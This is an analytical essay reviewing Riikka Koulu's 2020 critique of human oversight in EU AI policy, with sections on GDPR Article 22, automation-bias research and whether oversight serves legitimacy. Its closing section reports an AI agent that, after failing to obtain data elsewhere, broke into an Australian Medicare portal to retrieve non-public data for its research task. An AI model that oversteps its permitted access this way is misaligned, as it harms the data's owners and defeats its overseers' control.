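# Riikka Koulu's "Human control over automation: EU policy and AI ethics" (2020)

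## What had the EU proposed, and what did Koulu ask about it?

In 2018 and 2019 the European Union (EU) set out a policy for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI) under which people would stay in control of automated systems. In *Human Control over Automation*, the Finnish socio-legal scholar Riikka Koulu (2020) argues that this is a weak foundation for law. Decades of research had found that people supervise machines badly, but the EU's policy papers did not take this research into account. Human overseers may also do more to make automated decisions look legitimate than to make them safe.

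The article came out in the *European Journal of Legal Studies* in April 2020. Koulu was then an assistant professor at the University of Helsinki and director of its Legal Tech Lab, a research group on law, technology and society. The university's research portal lists Koulu as still running the lab, an associate professor since February 2023, and working on human oversight and interface design. Koulu's 2016 doctorate combined procedural law with legal theory, which probably explains why the article devotes little space to the software's accuracy and much more to what makes a decision rightful.

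The paper is about algorithmic decision-making (ADM), the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people. Public concern about ADM grew quickly after 2016, when the news outlet ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants for risk before sentencing, gave racialised defendants systematically higher scores than white ones. Governments, companies and campaign groups responded to such concerns with ethics guidelines. Koulu observes that these guidelines usually recommend human oversight, meaning that a person can monitor the system and step in.

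### The three EU documents

Koulu reads three texts closely. The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted the earliest, a strategy called *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018. The Commission aimed to build up industrial capacity and get more of the economy using AI, to prepare for changes in work and society, and to ensure "an appropriate ethical and legal framework". Much of the text is about money. The Commission estimated that private investment in AI in 2016 was €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America, and it wanted public and private spending together to reach at least €20 billion by the end of 2020.

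The European Commission barely mentioned human oversight in the strategy's chapter on ethics and law. It cited the existing data protection rule on automated decisions and added that someone dealing with an automated system may need to know how to reach a human and how to get a decision checked or corrected. Beyond that, it promised ethics guidelines by the end of the year.

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) in June 2018 to write the ethics guidelines. Nathalie Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the group as independent, with two jobs: to write the guidelines and to make policy and investment recommendations. It had 52 members, according to Larsson's *AI in the EU* (2021). The group published a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments on it, according to the Commission's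 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page. It published the final version on 8 April 2019.

In these Guidelines the group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and broke that down into seven requirements, the first of which is "human agency and oversight". Oversight protects human autonomy, meaning that people who deal with AI systems should keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves". The group also drew up an assessment list for practitioners. Its questions on oversight cover how far humans are involved, who oversees the system, when and with what tools that person can intervene, and whether a stop button or some other safe way to abort an operation exists.

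On the day the Guidelines appeared, the European Commission endorsed their seven requirements in a communication, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Commission repeated the passage on oversight almost word for word. It also stated that the Guidelines were non-binding and created no new legal obligations, and invited companies and public administrations to test the assessment list from June 2019.

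All three documents deal with AI in general. The European Commission contrasts an application that suggests an unsuitable book with one that misdiagnoses a cancer, and asks for less stringent supervision of the book recommender. Neither example is a legal decision. Koulu therefore asks a narrow question about texts with a very wide scope. This is fair, since later law was likely to be based on them, but they don't discuss asylum officers, for example, partly because they are general documents.

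### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The expert group distinguished three ways of arranging oversight. Its definitions are abstract, so suppose a benefits office buys software that reads each claim for housing support and recommends whether to grant it.

*Human in the loop* means the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". In the benefits office, a caseworker looks at every recommendation and can change it before a letter goes out.

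With a *human on the loop*, people can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it once it runs. An official would help decide which income records the software uses and when it should recommend refusal, and would then monitor refusal rates and complaints, without reading ordinary claims. Taken literally, the definition allows people only to monitor a running system, and it does not mention stopping it. The group can hardly have meant to rule that out, since its own assessment list includes a question about a stop button.

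A *human in command* can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide "when and how to use the system in any particular situation". This is the head of the benefits office, who might let the software approve claims but never refuse them, keep it from handling claims by people with disabilities, allow caseworkers to override it, or decide not to use it at all.

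Koulu treats the three arrangements as degrees of oversight, from step-by-step monitoring down to overall monitoring. They don't fit that order exactly, because the head of the office, who is in command, sees the fewest individual claims but has the most power over the system, including the power to put a caseworker back in the loop. An office could easily have all three at once.

The group attached two qualifications that matter for judging Koulu's criticism. First, it wrote that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". A benefits office that buys software to get through a backlog gains little if a caseworker has to redo each claim. Second, it wrote that, other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise, the more a system needs "more extensive testing and stricter governance". If the office removes caseworkers from the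 decisions, it should test the software more thoroughly before launch and control its use more tightly afterwards. The group did not specify how much testing would make up for an absent caseworker, but the passage shows that it regarded oversight as one safeguard among several. Koulu quotes the whole passage, including both qualifications.

The Commission made one small change when it copied the expert group's definitions into a footnote. The group defined a human in the loop as the *capability* for intervention in every cycle, while the Commission's version says "the human intervention in every decision cycle". A caseworker who could open every file but never does would meet the group's definition but not the Commission's. Nothing suggests that anyone intended the difference. But the question of whether oversight means the power to step in or the actual use of that power is close to Koulu's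 main complaint, and two official texts of the same date differ on it.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU already had binding law on automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of housing support clearly does.

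According to The DPO Centre's *Article 22* page, the right does not apply where the automated decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, where EU or national law authorises the decision and sets suitable safeguards, or where the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least provide a human who will intervene on its behalf, let the person put their point of view, and give them a way to contest the decision.

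So under Article 22, a human may be involved during the decision or after it. If a caseworker really decides each claim with the software's help, the decision is not solely automated and the article does not apply. If the software decides alone, the office needs one of the exceptions, and a human may be involved only afterwards, when a claimant asks for one. Whether the article applies therefore depends on what counts as a real decision by the caseworker. Koulu cites the legal scholar Maja Brkan for the view that approving the software's output without real review (rubber-stamping) is not enough, and that the overseer must have both the authority and the ability to change the result.

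Koulu's summary of Article 22 slightly overstates the protection it gives. Koulu presents the right to human intervention as the minimum standard for all the exceptions, but the paragraph containing that right covers only contract and consent. The decisions that interest Koulu most, such as those of a benefits office or an immigration service, are normally made under a statute. For decisions authorised by statute, Article 22 requires "suitable measures" and leaves the authorising law to specify them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission therefore says in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that the safeguards "may include" human intervention.

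### Koulu's question and why it could not wait

Koulu asks whether human control over automation is "a feasible legislative strategy" for dealing with the problems of automated legal decisions. To be feasible in this sense, a right or duty of human control must give adequate legal protection to the people the decisions affect, not just be workable in practice. Judging whether it does requires knowing what human supervisors can do and which problems the policy makers thought they were solving.

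Koulu deliberately limits the question to legal decisions. She sees a plain difference between an automated ruling on refugee status or citizenship and a search engine's use of algorithms to rank and select results. Legal decisions have enforceable consequences, and people expect them to be consistent, to respect the rule of law and to come from an authority entitled to make them. They therefore carry procedural safeguards that everyday automated choices do not, and Koulu asks whether human oversight should be one of them.

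Koulu considers the EU's guidelines important because they are *soft law*, meaning texts that bind nobody but shape how people see a problem and what later legislation says about it. Officials who later draft a statute will start from the concepts already in use. Critics had dismissed many AI ethics codes as "ethics-washing", too vague and too voluntary to restrain anyone. Koulu accepts much of that criticism but thinks the EU's texts are more influential than most, since they have the institution's authority behind them as well as whatever force their arguments have.

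The next step is *juridification*, the turning of a political or ethical idea into a binding legal concept. Suppose that parliament passes a law requiring a human to review every automated refusal of housing support. A claimant's lawyer can now argue that the reviewer never opened the file or had no power to overturn the result. But the lawyer cannot usefully argue in court that human reviewers in general fail to catch software errors and that the legislature chose the wrong remedy. Inside the legal system, Koulu writes, only criticism that accepts the law's own premises counts as valid, which legal theorists call immanent critique. The argument is then about whether this particular reviewer complied, and the political choice behind the rule and the question of whether oversight works are left out. It is therefore urgent to ask, before human control becomes a legal right, whether it can achieve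 what is promised.

This is persuasive about courts but less so about law as a whole. Koulu wavers, saying first that choices embedded in legal structures "cannot be fundamentally contested" and a sentence later that fundamental criticism becomes "more difficult". The milder claim is the defensible one, because legislatures can amend what they have enacted. For example, White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states had agreed their position for negotiations on amending the GDPR. But amendment is too slow to help a claimant who has already received a refusal letter.

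Koulu's warning also came rather late for data protection, where Article 22 of the GDPR had already made human intervention a legal right. In 2019, the EU had not yet settled whether to extend the same remedy to AI in general, and Koulu expected the existing rule to serve as the model. The EU did extend it in the AI Act of 2024. An essay on Verfassungsblog (2025) describes a human in the loop as the primary safeguard against the risks of automation in the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

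When Koulu was writing, that legislation had only been promised. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, had announced a comprehensive European approach to AI for her first 100 days in office, and Koulu suggests that this plan may explain why the Commission had so far used only soft law. The Commission published its White Paper on AI, the first outline of binding rules, on 19 February 2020 (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo et al., 2020, *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*). Koulu's article appeared two months later but does not discuss the White Paper, and its web references carry access dates from August and November 2019, so it criticises the policy as it stood at the end of 2019.

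## Why does Koulu think people supervise automation badly, and does the evidence agree?

Koulu's case against human control starts from research on pilots and plant operators, much of it decades older than the EU's policy. Koulu writes in the abstract that this research "undeniably" demonstrates the shortcomings of human control, but later concludes more mildly that the scope for such control "seems relatively narrow in practice". Koulu runs no experiment, and hardly any of the cited research covers caseworkers or judges. The findings may well apply to them, but showing this would take separate evidence.

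### The Fitts list

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation that contained 11 statements about which tasks people do better than machines and which machines do better. According to the list, people have the advantage in perception, judgement, improvisation and long-term memory, and machines in speed, power, computation, repetition, short-term memory and doing several things at once. Engineers could use the list to decide which tasks to automate.

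Koulu accepts that the list adequately described the machines of 1951, but objects to the human/machine dichotomy behind it, which assumes that designers can cleanly separate the two kinds of task and put the person in charge. The division was also never purely technical. According to the historian David Mindell, keeping the Apollo astronauts' hands on the controls also served a political goal, because it set a self-reliant American hero against a supposedly over-automated Soviet enemy.

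Koulu's evidence that the list still frames policy is uneven. Koulu argues that researchers increasingly cite it, and that even critics keep it at the centre of discussion by citing it. By that standard, Koulu's own article does the same. Koulu makes a better argument by quoting the legal scholar Meg Leta Jones, who says that lawmakers respond to automation problems by "simply inserting or removing a human from the loop", and that this backfires.

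The assumption was still around in 2025. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, warned against a "MABA-MABA trap" ("men are better at, machines are better at"). People fall into it when they assume that pairing a person with a machine is enough to get both human judgement and machine consistency. The EDPS gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Boeing assumed that an automatic system would handle routine stabiliser adjustments and that pilots would manage unusual situations. The pilots had too little training and information to override the system in an emergency, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

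### What automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and people do both badly. Automation also removes the easy work that kept the operator in practice for the hard parts.

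Koulu gives several reasons for this in a sentence and a footnote, which the benefits office with its housing-support software can illustrate. A caseworker who checks refusals for two weeks and finds nothing wrong gets bored and starts to skim. Staff lose their skills more slowly. Those who no longer work out entitlements from payslips forget how, newer colleagues never learn, and eventually nobody can recognise a wrong calculation. Alert fatigue, which Koulu takes from research on hospitals, sets in when software flags so many harmless cases that staff click through every warning, even when there is a real problem.

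Automation bias can affect even an alert and skilled reviewer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition of it as using a machine's result "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The caseworker, for example, sees "refuse" on the screen and reads the file as one that deserves refusal. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists.

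Researchers now apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Their position paper, like Koulu's article, draws on other people's studies.

In a passage that Koulu quotes in a footnote, Bainbridge predicted that there would "always be a substantial human involvement" in automated systems, because some operations are not worth the cost of automating and because the public will not accept high-risk systems without a human component. Koulu takes this to mean that complex automation needs human oversight. That reading goes a little too far, since neither reason is that a person makes the system safer. The second reason is closer to Koulu's suspicion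 that overseers are there to make decisions acceptable.

### Accidents and blame

Koulu next cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, whom the article mistakenly calls John. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that in some systems small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and spread before anyone can stop them because the parts depend so tightly on each other. He called these accidents "normal" because no simple design choice will prevent them, and thought it a mistake to blame them on one operator's error.

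Perrow's account applies less well to legal decisions than any other research Koulu cites. A wrong refusal of housing support causes harm over days or weeks, and an official can withdraw it. The account would fit better where several agencies share data automatically, so that one wrong income figure leads to a housing refusal, a tax demand and a fraud inquiry before anybody has looked at the figure.

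Madeleine Clare Elish's concept of the "moral crumple zone" transfers much better. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, and so protect the technical system, despite having had little control over it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. The pilots got the blame, although the system's design and its interaction with the crew had contributed. According to Elish, certification rules encourage this outcome because they treat only mechanical failure as the machine's fault, which leaves the pilot as the only other possible culprit.

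A caseworker who has two minutes for each file and signs every refusal letter is in a similar position. The caseworker can take the blame for the software's mistakes whether or not the review catches any of them, so Elish's argument would hold even if supervisors performed quite well.

The other findings need more care, because Koulu's summary of the research passes over differences between flying a plane and deciding a case. A pilot has seconds to act and cannot pause the flight, whereas a judge can adjourn and ask for another document. But a pilot soon finds out that something is wrong, while a caseworker who approves a mistaken refusal may never learn of the mistake.

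### Tests on people who decide about people

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines the question in government rather than in cockpits. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents on two disputed kinds of American software, criminal risk scores and a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County. The documents include the GDPR, a Canadian rule that a human must make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and a Washington State law that requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions made with facial recognition.

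Green compared what these policies require of overseers with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people cannot reliably do any of it. The policies rarely cited evidence that oversight works, and those that discussed the evidence mostly expressed doubts. Koulu makes the same complaint about three EU documents, but Green's sample is much larger. However, Green defines oversight as a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular result, so the finding doesn't cover the head of the benefits office, who decides whether to use the software at all. Green wants more control at that level, and would require agencies to show that their planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

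The European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, has since run its own large experiment. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train software that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account and a "fair" version did not.

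In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, picking one from each pair. 460 professionals worked without software, 474 used the fair version and 477 used the generic one. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. The researchers told those using the generic software that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

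Without software, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair version, the gender difference disappeared but the difference by nationality remained. With the generic version, which favoured men and Germans, the professionals did too, despite the warning. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. In their longer report for policymakers, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the researchers write that existing policies often assume human oversight will counteract AI bias, and that their results overturn this assumption.

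So the experiment supports Koulu's conclusion, but for a different reason, because the professionals did not defer to the software. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The software still moved their choices toward its recommendations, and their own preferences influenced those choices as well. The experiment took place online with a few euros at stake, and unlike legal decision-makers, the participants did not have to give reasons or face an appeal.

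Studies of American judges have found similar results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on judges who receive a computed risk score before deciding on bail or a sentence. They found that judges often override the score, that it has a modest effect on their decisions at most, and that the evidence so far does not suggest over-reliance. In the first randomised trial in a real court, with a sample of 1,891, decisions made with the score matched its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of decisions made without it. The trial evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*, so it is weak evidence about judges in general.

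People who override a machine can make its decision worse. In a study of Virginia sentencing that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, departures from the algorithm's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. In another study, of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they picked out relevant facts such as aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse gave weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. Almost all the human failings Koulu lists are ways of missing a machine's error, and the list leaves out reviewers who replace a correct result with a wrong one.

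### When review does help

The best evidence in favour of human involvement comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in an American county. Teams of about five social workers there have minutes to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the team could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would end up in foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in these families, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

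The teams did not simply follow the score. They discussed each case together and knew what the caller had just reported, whereas the algorithm used only past records. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score also did better than the score would have done alone. This second result is the one that matters for oversight, but it is less certain because it comes from a simulation. For legal and practical reasons, they could not let the algorithm decide for real families.

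An experiment on court work comes closer to Koulu's subject. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant never responds and the court checks only the creditor's papers. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases. Half the reviews came from students who saw an AI system's recommendations, each linked to the supporting passages in the case file. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average legal requirement than the others and about 26% faster. They caught most of the system's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

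The students had a generous amount of time, up to ten minutes for each case, while court staff spend about four. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 judgments that the court had granted without this system, and found that 4% had defects that should have ruled out a default judgment. Hurried people also miss errors in paperwork prepared by other people, so automation is only part of the problem.

Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence on oversight mixed and set out four conditions for oversight to work. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the case and the system, enough self-control to stay attentive and act, and the intention to prevent harm. The social workers seem to have met all four. The recruiters and bankers in the European experiment had the power to ignore the software, but some of them wanted to choose by gender or nationality, and training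 in the software's limits would not have changed that.

The kind of task matters as well. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish between setups where a person can only approve or block a result and setups where person and machine work on the problem together. They see automation bias, fatigue and lack of courage as significant risks when the person can only approve or block. Their argument is theoretical, but it fits the results from child protection. It also suggests that Koulu's pessimism is best founded for a reviewer who approves a queue of refusals that the system has already produced.

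Almost nobody has measured how such reviewers perform in ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most experiments use artificial verification tasks and that research in real settings is only beginning.

### An invented example

Suppose the software in the benefits office refuses 10,000 claims, 300 of them wrongly. A reviewer checks every refusal, catches 40% of the errors and overturns 1% of the correct refusals. These figures are invented.

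| | Reviewer overturns the refusal | Reviewer upholds the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 300 wrong refusals | 120 errors caught | 180 errors missed |
| 9,700 correct refusals | 97 new errors | 9,603 correct refusals upheld |

Human review reduces the office's wrong decisions from 300 to 277. The reviewer wrongly reverses only one correct refusal in a hundred, but correct refusals are so much more common than wrong ones that nearly half of all reversals are mistakes. The two kinds of error differ in seriousness, and a legislature might gladly overpay 97 people to help 120 who were wrongly refused. But 180 people still go without support they are owed, and the office can now truthfully tell them that a human reviewed the decision.

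If the software were more accurate, the same reviewer could make the results worse. If only 100 of the 10,000 refusals were wrong, the reviewer would correct 40 errors and add 99, raising the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 159.

In both cases the log shows 10,000 completed reviews. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that a checklist can show that a trained overseer and a stop button exist without showing that the overseer catches anything. They propose testing whether overseers at work notice faulty results and override them correctly. The benefits office could add claims with known answers to the reviewer's queue, some wrongly refused and some correctly refused. Such tests are expensive, and a good result in one office may not hold in another.

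## Does the article show that oversight serves legitimacy more than safety?

Koulu asks why EU policymakers rely on human review when it is so unreliable. She writes that either they are mistaken about what overseers can do, or oversight serves some purpose other than overseeing the machine. She favors the second explanation and suggests that the purpose is legitimacy, which makes a decision acceptable as a rightful use of authority, whether or not it is accurate. Her suspicion is reasonable, but the wording of three policy documents cannot establish it.

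### Reading a policy backwards

Koulu uses a method called "What's the Problem Represented to Be?" (WPR), which the political scientist Carol Bacchi developed under the influence of Michel Foucault. Bacchi starts from a government's response and works back to the problem it implies, whereas people usually assume that the problem exists first and the government then responds to it. Her principle is that what we propose to do about something indicates what we think is wrong.

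Suppose the benefits office's software has been refusing valid claims for housing support. The ministry could send caseworkers on a training course, which treats their lack of skill as the problem. It could instead fine the software company for every wrong refusal, which treats the company's carelessness as the problem, or add a human reviewer, which treats the lack of human involvement as the problem. Each response requires different people to change what they do, though the facts are the same.

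Koulu concentrates on four of Bacchi's questions: what assumptions lie behind this view of the problem, what it leaves unexamined, where it is silent, and whether one could think about the problem differently. Analysts are also supposed to scrutinize themselves in the same way. Koulu does this briefly, acknowledging that she took it as given that oversight often fails in repetitive monitoring, and that she was looking for how the texts divide action between people and machines. Someone looking for the Commission's economic agenda would have found other problems in the same pages.

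### What Koulu finds in the EU texts

In its 2018 strategy, the Commission describes AI as systems that "display intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and taking actions" and writes that AI technologies "require data to improve their performance". The expert group warns that AI systems may "harness sub-conscious processes" to manipulate people. In each phrase the software is the subject, and the people who built or bought it aren't mentioned. Koulu concludes that EU policymakers present the risks as coming from the technology itself, which makes it natural to put a human in charge of it.

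This also affects which laws the strategy covers. Its legal chapter deals with product liability, data protection, cybersecurity and intellectual property. Koulu points out that it leaves out competition law, which can steer what companies develop, and administrative and procedural law, which already protect people against bad official decisions.

Koulu calls the EU's wording "passive language", which is confusing because most of her examples are active sentences with a machine as the subject. One passive sentence she quotes is a stronger example. The Commission says that AI systems "should be developed in a manner which allows humans to understand" them, but doesn't say who should develop them that way.

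Koulu also finds that the policy documents do not discuss shared control, where people and machines both contribute to a decision. For example, software may select the income records for a housing support claim, a caseworker may correct one of them, and the software may then recalculate and refuse the claim. It is hard to say whether the caseworker or the software decided. Koulu notes that interaction between people and machines comes up only near the end of the 2019 communication, as a subject for research funding. Koulu slightly overstates the omission, because the expert group says in a passage quoted in the article that AI should "augment, complement and empower" human skills, which at least hints at collaboration. But in the same passage the group refers to allocating functions between humans and AI systems, much as Fitts did in 1951.

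Koulu finds nothing on what expertise an overseer needs, what should prompt an intervention, or whether people can do the work at all, and this gap matters most in practice. The assessment list has questions about who can step in, when and how, but no standard for a good answer. The benefits office could write "a caseworker, before the letter goes out, with an override button", and that answer would be complete whether the caseworker is a specialist with an hour for each file or a temp with two minutes.

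This is what the charge of vagueness means, and it is fair. General guidelines can't set how many minutes an overseer should spend on each file in every sector, but the expert group could have asked organisations to show that their overseers catch errors. It came closest when it asked whether organisations using AI in work processes have safeguards against overreliance on it, a question Koulu doesn't mention. So the research on automation bias had a slight influence on the Guidelines.

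### The people Koulu's reading misses

Developers appear more clearly in the Guidelines than Koulu suggests. She quotes the expert group as saying that AI systems "and the human beings behind them" must be worthy of trust. The group's definition of AI, which appears in the Guidelines' glossary and in a companion paper that Larsson quotes, begins with systems "designed by humans". The rest of the definition supports Koulu's view, since it describes these systems as perceiving, reasoning and deciding. Larsson also notes that the Commission's own definition centres on autonomy.

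The expert group gives people duties as well. Developers should apply the seven requirements when they design a system, and organisations that deploy it should make sure it meets them. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU High-Level Expert Group on AI calls for transparency & non-discrimination* (2019) quotes the instruction to "develop, deploy and use AI systems" according to ethical principles, which only people and organisations can follow. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019) reports that stakeholders welcomed the concrete guidance for "developers, suppliers and users of AI". The last requirement, accountability, covers audits, reports of harmful effects and redress for those affected. Larsson places it among the Guidelines' central issues.

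Some sentences that Koulu counts as giving agency to machines are also ordinary product rules. One of her examples is "AI systems should support human autonomy and decision making". A building code may likewise require a staircase to support a certain weight, and everyone understands that the builder has to comply.

Koulu overstates most when she reads the expert group as implying that human control would be enough to make AI ethical. Oversight is half of one requirement out of seven, and the group said that human intervention in every decision is often undesirable and wanted more testing where oversight is weak. A more modest criticism holds because the strategy says little about who builds and buys these systems. The Guidelines say more, but their duties are too general to settle whether the benefits office or its software supplier must correct a wrong refusal.

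### From poor supervision to legitimacy

Koulu spreads the legitimacy argument over several pages. In order, it runs:

1. People supervise automated systems poorly.
2. EU policymakers nevertheless favour human oversight as a safeguard.
3. Either they are mistaken about what it can do, or it serves another purpose.
4. Law traditionally ties the justification of a decision to a human agent.
5. So the human may be there to justify automated decisions.

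The fourth step needs explaining. Law recognises only human beings and organisations with legal personhood as decision-makers. An official signs a ruling even if it was produced by forms, databases and three departments. Koulu calls this law's "human-facedness". When software takes over most of the work, keeping an official at the end of the process preserves this familiar form. Koulu also cites the legal philosopher John Danaher, who holds that a legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it.

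Koulu is mostly tentative about the conclusion. She first poses it as a question, followed by "This would suggest", and later writes that the emphasis on human agency "may serve a purpose outside monitoring automation". In between, however, she states flatly that the policy documents "use human control to justify the increase of automation". The preceding pages don't support that much confidence, so it is better to judge the argument by its cautious version.

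Even that version is weak at the third step, because Koulu never rules out that the drafters simply made a mistake, and her main finding favours that explanation. If they wrote about oversight without drawing on decades of research into how it fails, they may not have known the research. Or they may have known it and thought that imperfect review was better than none, which the mixed evidence allows.

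Ease is another possible explanation, besides error and legitimacy. In her conclusion, Koulu says that human control is tempting because it is easy. A legislature creates a right to oversight, engineers build in a way to exercise it, and nobody has to fight over who holds power in society. She also notes that the GDPR's rule on human intervention formed the basis for the new framework. Officials who choose an easy measure that is already in law need not be ignorant or seeking legitimacy.

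Finding out what the drafters wanted would require drafts and minutes, or interviews with some of the 52 members of the expert group, but Koulu uses only the finished texts. WPR is also not designed to uncover motives. In a footnote, Koulu quotes Bacchi's explanation that the method does not imply that governments deliberately represent an issue in a particular way. "Purpose" is therefore an unfortunate word for what Koulu could find.

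The texts contain some direct evidence that policymakers wanted public acceptance, though Koulu makes little use of it in the legitimacy argument. The expert group says that without trustworthy systems "their uptake might be hindered", and Koulu infers that a central worry was that people would not use AI. But a group that hoped to earn trust by making systems safe would have written the same sentence. That worry also fits markets better than public offices, because shoppers can decline to buy an AI product they distrust, while someone who needs housing support can't claim it from another state.

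### Two meanings of legitimacy

Koulu does not settle whether legitimacy means that people accept a decision or that the decision deserves acceptance. If a reviewer's signature only reassures claimants, oversight is close to a deception. But a claimant may be owed a person who listens, gives reasons and answers for the result, even if the refusal rate stays the same. If so, it is a mistake to treat oversight that serves legitimacy as discreditable or as a poor substitute for safety. Danaher's point about participation concerns this second kind of legitimacy. A reviewer who approves refusals unread gives claimants neither safety nor legitimacy of this kind.

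The best defense of Koulu's argument is to base it on the law's effects rather than the drafters' motives. If a law requires a human reviewer but doesn't require the review to work, offices will reliably appoint a reviewer without making the review work. They can then point to that person when someone complains. Policymakers who sincerely overrate human supervision could cause this by accident, so Koulu doesn't need to rule out error, and researchers can test whether the effect occurs.

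Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Humanwashing*. They use the term, modelled on "greenwashing", for advertising a "human in the loop" mainly to make a system look good. They cite Green's argument that oversight policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". They also describe a legal incentive. The EU's proposed AI liability directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, so a company could benefit from claiming that one did.

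Article 22 of the GDPR creates a similar temptation, because it does not apply when a caseworker really makes the decision, and a claimant will find it hard to prove that the caseworker did not. This supports Koulu's argument about legal effects. But Wilson and colleagues argue from the literature and do not measure how often organisations use a nominal reviewer as cover.

### Does a human overseer make a decision seem fairer?

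If oversight makes automation acceptable to the public, people should rate an automated decision as fairer when they learn that a human oversees it. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an experiment that tested this with 267 participants and a fictional loan application. In the experiment, published in 2023, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues varied whether applicants received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process and whether applicants could contest the result. Explanations made participants feel better informed, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

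That result counts against the view that a human in the loop wins people over, but it comes from only one study, and failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. The participants had no real loan at stake, and they were judging a lender, from whom they may expect less than from a court or an immigration service.

The result concerns legitimacy in the sense of public acceptance. It doesn't affect Koulu's claim about law, because under Article 22 a decision's legal position depends on whether a human took part, regardless of how claimants feel. The result also suggests that if a benefits office wants claimants to see its procedure as fair, it might do better to offer a usable appeal than to publicize its human reviewers.

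### Software that does act on its own

One of Koulu's objections to treating AI as an agent is now dated. Most applications at the time were narrow tools, and she suspected that policymakers were echoing fears about a general AI that did not exist.

On the morning of 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body, then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. It would be false to write that a developer broke in, because the agent did.

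Who is responsible for the break-in is a separate question, and Koulu's complaint still applies to it. OpenAI was responsible for the agent's lack of the safeguards typical of its public models. The company had documented the incident by 12 August but did not notify the Australian agency until 10 September, when it wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later.

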